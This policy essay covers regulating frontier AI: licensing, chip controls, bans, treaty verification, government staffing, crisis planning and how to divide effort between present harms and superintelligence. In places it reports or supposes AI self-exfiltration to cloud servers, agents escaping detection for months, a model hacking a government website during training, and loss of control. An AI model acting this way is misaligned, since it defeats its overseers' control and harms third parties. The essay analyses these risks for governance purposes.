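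Amodei's November essay asks for far more than the October draft. It would let regulators block training and internal use as well as release, and let states pass stricter laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, agrees with much of the essay but says Anthropic has promoted only one federal bill, the weak one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as saying that somebody should write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic should say publicly whether it supports it.

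An order also works only if the developer can obey it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut those systems down. Nobody can shut down a model whose weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) are already public, because anyone may have a copy.

### Licences to train or release

Under a licence, the developer has to show that a model is safe enough before going ahead, instead of the government having to show that it is dangerous. Medicines regulators work this way, and Amodei's proposals come close to it. Government agencies or licensed evaluators would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. A qualified agency, perhaps CAISSI, would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that Amodei suggests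 no values for these thresholds.

He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next AI without human involvement. METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at one company, so 60 days would be too short for a comparable review and 90 days barely enough, though the agency could extend the period. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, still considers the waiting periods too short and says that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

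Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case licensing would just give risky development official approval. That would be true if a regulator approved models whenever it found no proof of danger, but it could instead refuse a licence whenever the evidence of safety is poor. In October, METR called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate, so a regulator this strict might have refused models that METR thought low-risk.

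The FRONTIER Act would license the evaluators but not the models themselves. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models directly. Private evaluators could recruit more easily than an agency, but there might be too few of them. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the newsletter writer amuse compares the result to a city where three firms inspect all the bridges and every appointment takes nine months. New companies could run out of money while waiting to be evaluated.

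The bill reduces that danger by requiring ongoing outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's AI is. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A company with such a plan could spend $10 billion on a model, use it only internally and never reach the revenue threshold.

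### Controlling chips

Chips are easier to count than ideas because few companies can make the most advanced ones and a large training run needs a great many. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second but runs at perhaps 40% of that speed during training. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, therefore takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. With cooling, they would use around 45 megawatts, which would be hard to hide.

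The threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, 4,000 chips could do the work of the original 32,000 after two years. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Legislators therefore can't assume that every leading model exceeds the threshold, although SB 53 still covers a company that has trained even one model above it.

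Export controls limit what a rival country can buy. Amodei supports three bills to strengthen them, including the Chip Security Act, which as introduced in 2025 would require checks on the location of exported chips. He also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one abroad. These controls slow a competitor but don't make American developers more careful.

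### Banning superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligent AI. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution. Developers would need federal approval before deploying other advanced systems. Supporters include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

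The definition is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet this test. A second test covers systems capable of disempowering humanity, a capability nobody could safely confirm by experiment.

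A ban on development also has to take effect before the forbidden system exists. Officials would need an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computing or a score on dangerous tasks, and would face the same measurement problems as a licensing agency. Some technology bans have held. Britain outlawed reproductive human cloning in 2001, and nobody has credibly shown a cloned baby anywhere since, though hardly anyone had a strong financial or military reason to clone a person.

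In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning. This position has some political support, as more than 70 British parliamentarians have called for a ban. Britain could enforce a ban against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the research. A British ban would matter more if it became the basis for a treaty.

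### The new Congress and the veto

President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and dismissed the industry's calls to slow down. Congress would probably have to override his veto to pass any strong law. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
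|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks 60 votes are possible, because some Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI and four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. He doubts a strong bill could get 67. Congress could still pass popular measures such as better protection against the theft of model weights, or attach provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Senators could also block nominees for AI posts, and committees could make company staff testify under oath.

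In September, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that the current Congress does not finish by early January.

### Whether one country can act alone

Opponents of limits say that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On those figures, the United States could stay ahead if it delayed for a few months, but not if it paused indefinitely. The lead also depends on chip exports and on what Chinese developers learn from American research and products. If spies can steal American model weights,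 as Wiblin thinks is entirely possible, slower American progress would slow China too.

The deeper difficulty is that each country may want to race whatever the other does. Suppose that holding back together is worth 10 to each of two rivals, racing together is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Let r be the value of racing alone, and q the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back pays when 10q > rq + 2(1 − q). If r is below 12, this means

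q > 2 / (12 − r).

If r is 4, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 25% likely to do the same, and if r is 8, the threshold rises to 50%. Once r reaches 10, holding back is never the better choice, even if inspectors can guarantee that the rival will comply. A government will set r high if it expects the winner of the race to dominate the world, and low if it expects the winner to lose control of its own AI. Persuading both governments of the danger may therefore have to come before verification. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would also lower r, but at the risk of war.

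Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in a 2016 model of an AI race that the danger can rise as teams learn more about one another's abilities, because teams in a close race skimp on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their loss curves, which could raise the danger in the same way unless a common limit follows.

Smaller countries have some power too. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that manufacturers of the most advanced chips depend on, and the European Union can keep a model off a large market. These countries can slow development or make it less profitable, but they cannot stop an American or Chinese developer from using a model internally.

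### What an agreement would have to verify

Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what the largest data centres are doing with them, and whether any model exceeds the agreed limit. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the data centres are doing. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply training records that accounted for the fingerprints. The inspectors would then repeat small parts of the training to verify the records.

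Random sampling makes this practical. If a fraction f of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them by checking

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips. A run on 32,000 of them requires only about 90 checks, and one on 4,000 requires about 750. The calculation assumes that the register is complete. Inspectors would need other methods, such as tracing sales and watching electricity use, to find chips that never entered it. They could also miss a stolen model that somebody improves in many small runs.

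### Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

The most encouraging precedent may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles within four years, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile plant in the other's country. The two governments distrusted each other but accepted intrusive checks once both wanted the missiles gone. Data centres are harder to inspect than missile plants, however, because a missile is a large object and a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one.

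The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, faces a problem closer to AI's because ordinary factories use some of the same chemicals as weapons makers. Its inspectors visit commercial plants under rules that protect trade secrets. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, hid part of its programme, and its air force used sarin again in 2017. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none has done so.

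Treaties without inspectors have a worse record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has none, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. But governments did not agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and it let five countries keep their weapons. A treaty that let two countries keep superintelligence would not remove the danger of losing control of it.

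### International steps so far

Existing international bodies mostly discuss AI or share information about it. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and give poorer countries access to AI. The organization would need very different powers to inspect data centres. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, neither of which can impose limits. The Council of Europe's AI convention, open for signature since 2024, is legally binding but excludes national defence.

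The United States and China have taken a smaller step that is more directly relevant to accidents. Amodei welcomes White House moves in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack, although it provides no means of verification.

### The case against strong limits

Rules written early may be wrong, especially a cap on pretraining loss or a fixed computing threshold. Anthropic's October draft would make such mistakes hard to correct because it overrides state laws on frontier AI and never lets the Commerce Department set standards. Letting an agency update the rules solves this problem but gives its officials more discretion.

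A regulator with discretion to halt AI models could misuse it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI without addressing how to control the regulator. An official who can halt any model can also punish a company for its politics, and the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry. Requiring a judge's approval in advance protects companies well but is slow. A better compromise would let the regulator suspend a model immediately but require the regulator to justify the suspension to a court within days.

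Limits also mean giving up some of AI's benefits, and delaying those benefits can lead to deaths. The number of deaths depends on what a limit covers. The stroke program and the smoke cameras do not need a new frontier model, so hospitals and fire agencies could keep using and improving them during a pause in frontier training. They would go without whatever the next generation of general-purpose models would have added, such as better diagnosis of rare diseases.

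## Measuring and building a government's capacity

A limit on AI has little effect unless a public body has the people, money and equipment to enforce it. Institutional capacity means a body's ability to do its job, as distinct from its formal duty to do it. The EU's AI Office, for example, had only 36 people in its evaluation unit when it gained its enforcement powers.

### A comparison of 24 countries

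The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares how well 24 countries have prepared for risks from advanced AI. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Most of the writing group work at Chinese institutions, chiefly Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the programme. Contributors included the AI developers Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent.

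Using only public information, the researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and grouped them into 22 indicators. They graded each country on each indicator as S (the best), A, B, C or D. To get an A for incident reporting, for example, a country needs an official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, and a public record of the authorities handling a real incident. A country with only the legal duty gets a B.

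| Area | Share of grades that were S or A | Weakest indicator, with countries graded S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation: 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems: 6 of 24 |
| Cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises: 7 of 24 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting: 6 of 24 |
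| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Control over deployment: 5 of 24 |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models: 5 of 24 |

Governments seem to find it easier to create bodies and write standards than to test models or handle incidents. Sixteen countries scored well on standard-setting, more than twice as many as did on incident reporting.

The grades are a poor guide to how well any one country would cope. A country can get an A for resources and implementation without a dedicated budget if it has a permanent body, binding rules for the government's own AI and something like a training course for civil servants. None of the 130 facts covers how many experts a regulator employs, how fast it acts or whether a minister can overrule it. The researchers also counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, and allowed state laws to count, so the United States could get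 credit for California's reporting rules.

Other errors make countries look worse than they are. A government that tests models in secret gets no credit for it, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed arrangements that exist. They sensibly give no country an overall score or rank.

### Capability-based planning

Governments often prepare for emergencies by ranking them by likelihood and harm. From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register, but the country's plans did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that AI is too unpredictable for this kind of ranking. They propose that governments adopt a method from defence planners, who imagine many different emergencies and ask what the government would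 need to be able to do in each, without estimating how likely any of them is.

They cover four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each threat, they choose three features that a scenario can have or lack, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. For loss of control, one feature is whether AI has already begun to improve itself. Choosing the features in advance keeps planners from writing eight versions of the same scenario. The United States once based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and this skewed the list towards terrorism.

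A capability combines an action with a target, such as cutting off computing power. The planners ask five questions about each capability in each scenario:

1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. How much would it change the outcome, on a scale from 1 to 3?
3. Is it necessary, or could something else replace it?
4. How harmful would its side effects be, from 1 to 3?
5. Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?

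Suppose an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's computers to servers rented from cloud companies. Mengesha and colleagues mention this scenario, but the times and ratings here are invented. The developer notices after 12 hours and calls the government. By day 3 the copies are running at five cloud companies in the same country, and by day 14 they have spread to a dozen countries.

One useful capability would be ordering cloud companies to switch off the servers. The order is needed from the start, but the government can't give it until it knows about the crisis, so the planners rate it as if it came at hour 12. They rate its effect as 3 because it could end the crisis, and they consider it necessary because the response fails if the copies keep running. They rate its side effects as 2 because the companies might also cut off innocent customers, perhaps including a hospital.

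The order would still work on day 3 but not on day 14, when many of the servers are abroad. An unprepared government probably could not issue it by day 3, because officials would first have to find a legal power, identify the servers and reach five companies. The table adds two other capabilities.

| Capability | Effect | Necessary | Side effects | Possible by day 3 without preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
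| Switching off rented servers | 3 | Yes | 2 | No |
| Putting one public body in charge | 2 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Acting jointly with other governments | 2 | Yes | 1 | No |

A government would choose the first if it wants only capabilities that could end the crisis, and the other two if it wants to avoid harming bystanders. If the developer took two months to notice the escape, as OpenAI did with its agents, all three would come too late, and the government would do better to invest in detection.

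In their pilot, Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13. The researchers estimated the gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. The gap was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing bodies could handle part of the emergency.

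A response that needs 12 capabilities at once can often fail even when each one is fairly reliable. If each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 work together only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Each would have to work about 99% of the time for the whole response to work 90% of the time. A response that needs only three capabilities, each 90% reliable, would succeed 73% of the time.

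The paper acknowledges that its pilot is too small to support firm conclusions. Rating all 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios would take up to 9,100 judgments from each rater, many of them guesses about things no government has tried. The ratings also assume a generic competent government, so they describe the capabilities a country would need without measuring which ones it already has.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the two highest-ranked capabilities under most ways of setting priorities. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend that governments choose a lead body for each kind of crisis and check its working contacts with developers and allies. Both steps need so few resources that they are worth taking even if the pilot's numbers are wrong.

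Britain could take the method further through its National Capabilities Assessment, which examined all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities in 2026. But the risk register lists AI as a long-term risk, not a possible sudden emergency, and no department is responsible for working out what an AI emergency would require. The October Budget may fill part of this gap. It provides £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). A month earlier, the public learned that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website during training, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports.

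### Pay and hiring

By June 2026, nearly 20,000 IT workers had left the US federal government under the Trump administration, a net loss of about 16,700 after new hires, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). The administration's main remedy is Tech Force, which hires early-career engineers for two-year terms. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 were at work by November, half the goal of 1,000 for the first group. Meeting that goal would replace about 6% of the net loss. Most of those who left were probably not AI specialists, but agencies also need ordinary engineers to run their systems and keep their data usable.

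The Tech Force had more trouble getting candidates into jobs than finding them. The Office of Personnel Management vets applicants once and sends the same list to many agencies, so they don't each have to repeat the work. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* reports that just over 700 people were on these lists. Only about 10 people had started work by May. Officials blamed slow onboarding, and the Defense Department also has trouble with security clearances.

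Other agencies have similar delays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took an average of 148 days to hire someone in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026).

Two-year terms bring in people with recent experience, but many regulatory disputes last longer. The FDA's dispute over the drug Makena took four years. A company in such a dispute could wait for the officials who understand its product to leave.

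The EU has more permanent structures but hires slowly. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the AI Office's two enforcement units employed 71 people in August 2026. The Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to around 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 in those two units. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

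The new posts are open only to EU citizens and begin with a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to six years in total, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Earlier adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also reports that some candidates took other jobs while waiting for an answer, and that at least two of the office's staff moved to the UK AI Security Institute.

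The British institute gets around civil service pay scales with a "technical talent allowance". A 2025 advert on the job site Jobijoba offered £145,000, a £68,770 base salary plus a £76,230 allowance. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advert, *Research Scientist, AISI*, offered £85,000 to £135,000. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

These salaries are far below what frontier developers pay, yet the institute has hired senior people from those companies. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist came from Google DeepMind. A government evidently doesn't have to match private pay to recruit good people. The institute also offers access to leading models and avoids much of the usual bureaucracy, so its success in recruiting can't be credited to the allowance alone.

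### Secondments and conflicts of interest

Governments can also borrow experts from companies. Tech Force has 37 partner companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. These companies nominate managers, who take unpaid leave to work for the government. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that the companies will help Tech Force members find private-sector jobs after their government service.

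An engineer on leave from xAI might help decide which company's model an agency buys, or see a rival's unreleased model while testing it for the government. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances, or the finances of a company that has promised them a job, unless they get a waiver. This law probably covers the engineer, but it does not cover a recruit who hopes to work for OpenAI in two years and does not want to annoy the company.

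A government could bar its model testers, for a year after they leave, from joining any company whose models they tested. A long ban would put off the people the government most wants to hire, so the ban should be narrow, and the government could pay former testers while it lasts. There is little conflict of interest when a borrowed engineer repairs a benefits agency's databases, so agencies could give borrowed staff that kind of work and leave model testing to permanent employees.

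### Shared expert teams

A small regulator that needs an AI expert for two days a month can't justify hiring one, but 20 such regulators together need 40 days a month and could share two full-time experts. The EU's AI Office helps national authorities in this way, and Britain's planned Wildfires AI Unit could do the same for fire services. In the United States, the personnel office sells agencies help through an AI Governance and Adoption Program, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*. Charging a fee discourages frivolous requests, but the agencies with the least expertise may also have the least money.

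Sharing works best if the regulators need help at different times. A flaw in a general-purpose model would affect many sectors at once, so all 20 regulators might need help in the same week. The two experts would then need four weeks to give each regulator its two days. A shared team should therefore have a reserve, such as university researchers who already have security clearances and have agreed to help in an emergency.

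### Computing and secure funding

Testing AI requires computing power and access to models, and the companies being tested are often the easiest source of both. Britain's October Budget set aside £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a new laboratory. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Valued at the prices the companies charge, their contribution could exceed the government's. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) quotes the AI minister as saying, about technology in general, that Britain cannot "rely entirely on technology built overseas".

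The credits will probably let the laboratory do more research. They would be a greater problem for a body that has to judge the donors, because it might hesitate to publish a finding that could lead them to withdraw its access. A government can reduce that risk by buying its own computing power and giving testers a legal right to use the models.

Funding also has to last long enough for experts to risk leaving other jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute received another £120 million in the Budget, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). That is almost twice what the institute spends in a year. By contrast, the Commission warns in its advert for the AI Office that it may postpone or cancel recruitment, depending on the EU budget.

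Fees can make a regulator less dependent on annual budgets. The NRC recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates and charges them about $318 per hour of professional work. But a regulator that bills by the hour loses income if companies stop applying, so it has a reason to please them. A levy fixed by law would avoid this. A 0.2% levy on a frontier developer with $5 billion in revenue would raise $10 million, as much as CAISSI's yearly budget. No arrangement is completely safe from politics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, stopped requesting money it was entitled to.

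### Regulators' own use of AI

AI could let a small staff do more. Dave and colleagues, who work at two US national laboratories, designed a system for reviewing nuclear reactors. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission send a company formal questions about its design, and one review of a small reactor produced more than 4,000 questions. Under the proposed system, an AI agent for the regulator would question an agent for the company and store every message in a permanent log. The agents would settle simple factual questions themselves. If an answer revealed a serious gap, the regulator's agent would draft a formal request, and a human reviewer would decide whether to send it.

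Dave and colleagues tried this in a mock review of fault-detection software. The agents settled two rounds of questions in under two minutes, whereas one formal round at the NRC usually takes 60 to 90 days. In another exchange, the regulator's agent found that the test reports lacked an independent quality check and drafted a formal request. But the same team built both agents, so the trial could not test how the system would deal with a company trying to hide a weakness.

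They then estimated the cost and duration of a full review:

| How the review works | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| People write and answer the questions | $89 million | 42 months |
| Each side uses AI, but people exchange formal documents | $54–73 million | 21 months |
| AI agents exchange routine questions directly | $21–44 million | 15 months |

The savings depend largely on how much human work AI can replace, which Dave and colleagues estimated themselves. In their middle case, AI replaces 72% of the work on complex questions and 55% on entirely new problems. If it replaced only 30% of both, the review would cost about $61 million, and the saving would fall from 68% to 31%.

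The length of the review would still depend largely on human reviewers. The estimate assumes that they check three drafts a day that deal with new kinds of problem, so 252 drafts take 84 days. At half that speed, the whole review would take just under the White House's limit of 18 months. The estimate also leaves out the harm from mistakes that AI misses but a person would have caught. If nearly all the drafts are good, reviewers may stop reading carefully, so a regulator should test reviewers by planting errors in some drafts, as airports test their screeners.

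Faster analysis is of little use if nobody acts on it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes an evaluation of software that identified fraudulent companies for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

A regulator that uses AI may also depend on the companies it oversees. METR had to use an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents and found the model's analysis too credulous. Using a rival's model avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the two models may share blind spots, and the rival may benefit if the findings are harsh. A regulator could run an open model on its own computers, although open models are usually less capable. Having a second model ready also protects against interruptions. When export controls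 forced Anthropic to suspend its two best models in June 2026, any agency that relied on them would probably have needed a substitute for almost three weeks.

### The balance between state and society

AI could also make a government too powerful. According to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a free society can exist only in a "narrow corridor," where the state is strong enough to govern but not so strong that citizens can't restrain it. Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could push countries out of this corridor in either direction. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

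People's freedom depends partly on the limits on what officials can do. A tax office with 1,000 inspectors can't examine ten million small businesses closely, so it has to concentrate on the cases that look most serious. With capable AI it could examine them all, and would probably find at least a minor mistake in most. An official could then punish the government's critics for real violations while ignoring everyone else's. Replacing employees with software would also make it easier for a leader to misuse an agency, because doing so today requires many employees to cooperate, and some refuse or talk to journalists.

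Keeping AI out of government is also dangerous, because the state could fall behind companies and criminals that use it. A company could use AI to produce 10,000 pages of objections overnight, and a regulator without AI might need months to read them. Criminals could use AI to commit fraud faster than the police could investigate it. If this happened often enough, people might stop expecting the state to protect them and start paying private companies to do it.

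In an article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, Bullock recommends stronger privacy protection, human approval of important decisions, and exercises in which officials practise governing with advanced AI. Human approval would catch some of the software's mistakes, but it gives little protection if the approving official is the one abusing the system. Outsiders also need to see what the agency did. The log that Dave and colleagues propose would record every exchange, but the agency would control access to it. An auditor with a legal right to read the log could compare the violations the agency punished with a random sample of those it let pass.

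## Dividing effort between present harms and superintelligence

An engineer who spends a week testing whether an unreleased model can evade its developer's controls cannot spend that week checking hospital software. Governments employ few people who can do either job, so researchers and campaigners argue about which should come first and whether the two kinds of work compete.

### Three positions

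Many critics want governments to put present harms first. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already doing damage. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, reports that it called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. (An existential risk is a danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future.) *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also thought such fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The article also complains, on behalf of poorer countries, that wealthy people worried about future suffering can overlook people suffering now.

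Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that policymakers with shrinking resources should spend most of their time on urgent harms and deal with superintelligence later. Part of its argument was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research as well as an ordinary technician. That claim is now out of date, and METR attributes most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI. The point about scarce resources still holds, but the time to deal with superintelligence is now much closer.

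Others fear the opposite, that present harms will take up all of regulators' capacity. A misdiagnosed patient can complain, sue or call a journalist, but a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to do so. A regulator that only responds to complaints will therefore never address it, even though it may be the one harm that nobody can reverse.

Others deny that governments have to choose. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing systems can make later catastrophes more likely. For instance, disinformation could leave the public so distrustful that it ignores real emergency warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues more broadly that concern about one danger from AI seldom reduces concern about another.

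A simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose spending x on present harms brings a benefit of *a*√x, and spending y on frontier dangers brings *b*√y, so each extra pound achieves less than the one before. The best way to divide a fixed budget is then

x / y = (*a* / *b*)².

If *a* and *b* are equal, each kind of work should get half the money. If *b* is three times *a*, frontier work should get 90%, and if it is ten times *a*, 99%. Diminishing returns are a reason to fund both, but not necessarily equally. Most of the dispute is about *b*, which depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and how much government money could do to prevent it. Someone who thinks extinction is a million times worse than a year of wrong diagnoses can still set *b* low if they doubt that another testing unit would change anything.

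### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's catastrophic risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five short news items about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be consistent across topics.

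The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower any rating of immediate harms, which people thought more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. The only hint that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms was in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. This drop was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11, which is indistinguishable from no change.

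This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about two things at once. It is much weaker evidence about governments, because a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, while a committee has to divide limited time between extinction and hiring software. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

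Talk of extinction may not even be effective at getting public attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They are campaigners looking for messages that work, so their finding is partly advice to their own side. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish opinion articles about AI emphasised short-term risks more from 2022 onwards, even though ChatGPT made warnings of extinction famous at that time.

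Experts don't divide neatly into those worried about present harms and those worried about superintelligence. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of them, the centralisation of power by 23.5%, and disinformation by 22.1%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. The top two are also hard to class as either present harms or superintelligence.

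### Where legislatures and agencies put their effort

American state legislatures have worked mostly on present harms. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 AI laws enacted between January and 1 July. Fourteen were about companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Connecticut had also enacted protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, and Illinois legislators had passed a bill requiring yearly outside audits of such developers. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new laws in 2025, of which two, in California and New York, were about the safety of frontier models.

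These counts understate the effort that went into regulating frontier AI, because one California law covers most of the leading American developers, while each state has to pass its own rule on insurers. Still, the 109 laws give little reason to conclude that superintelligence has taken over the legislative agenda.

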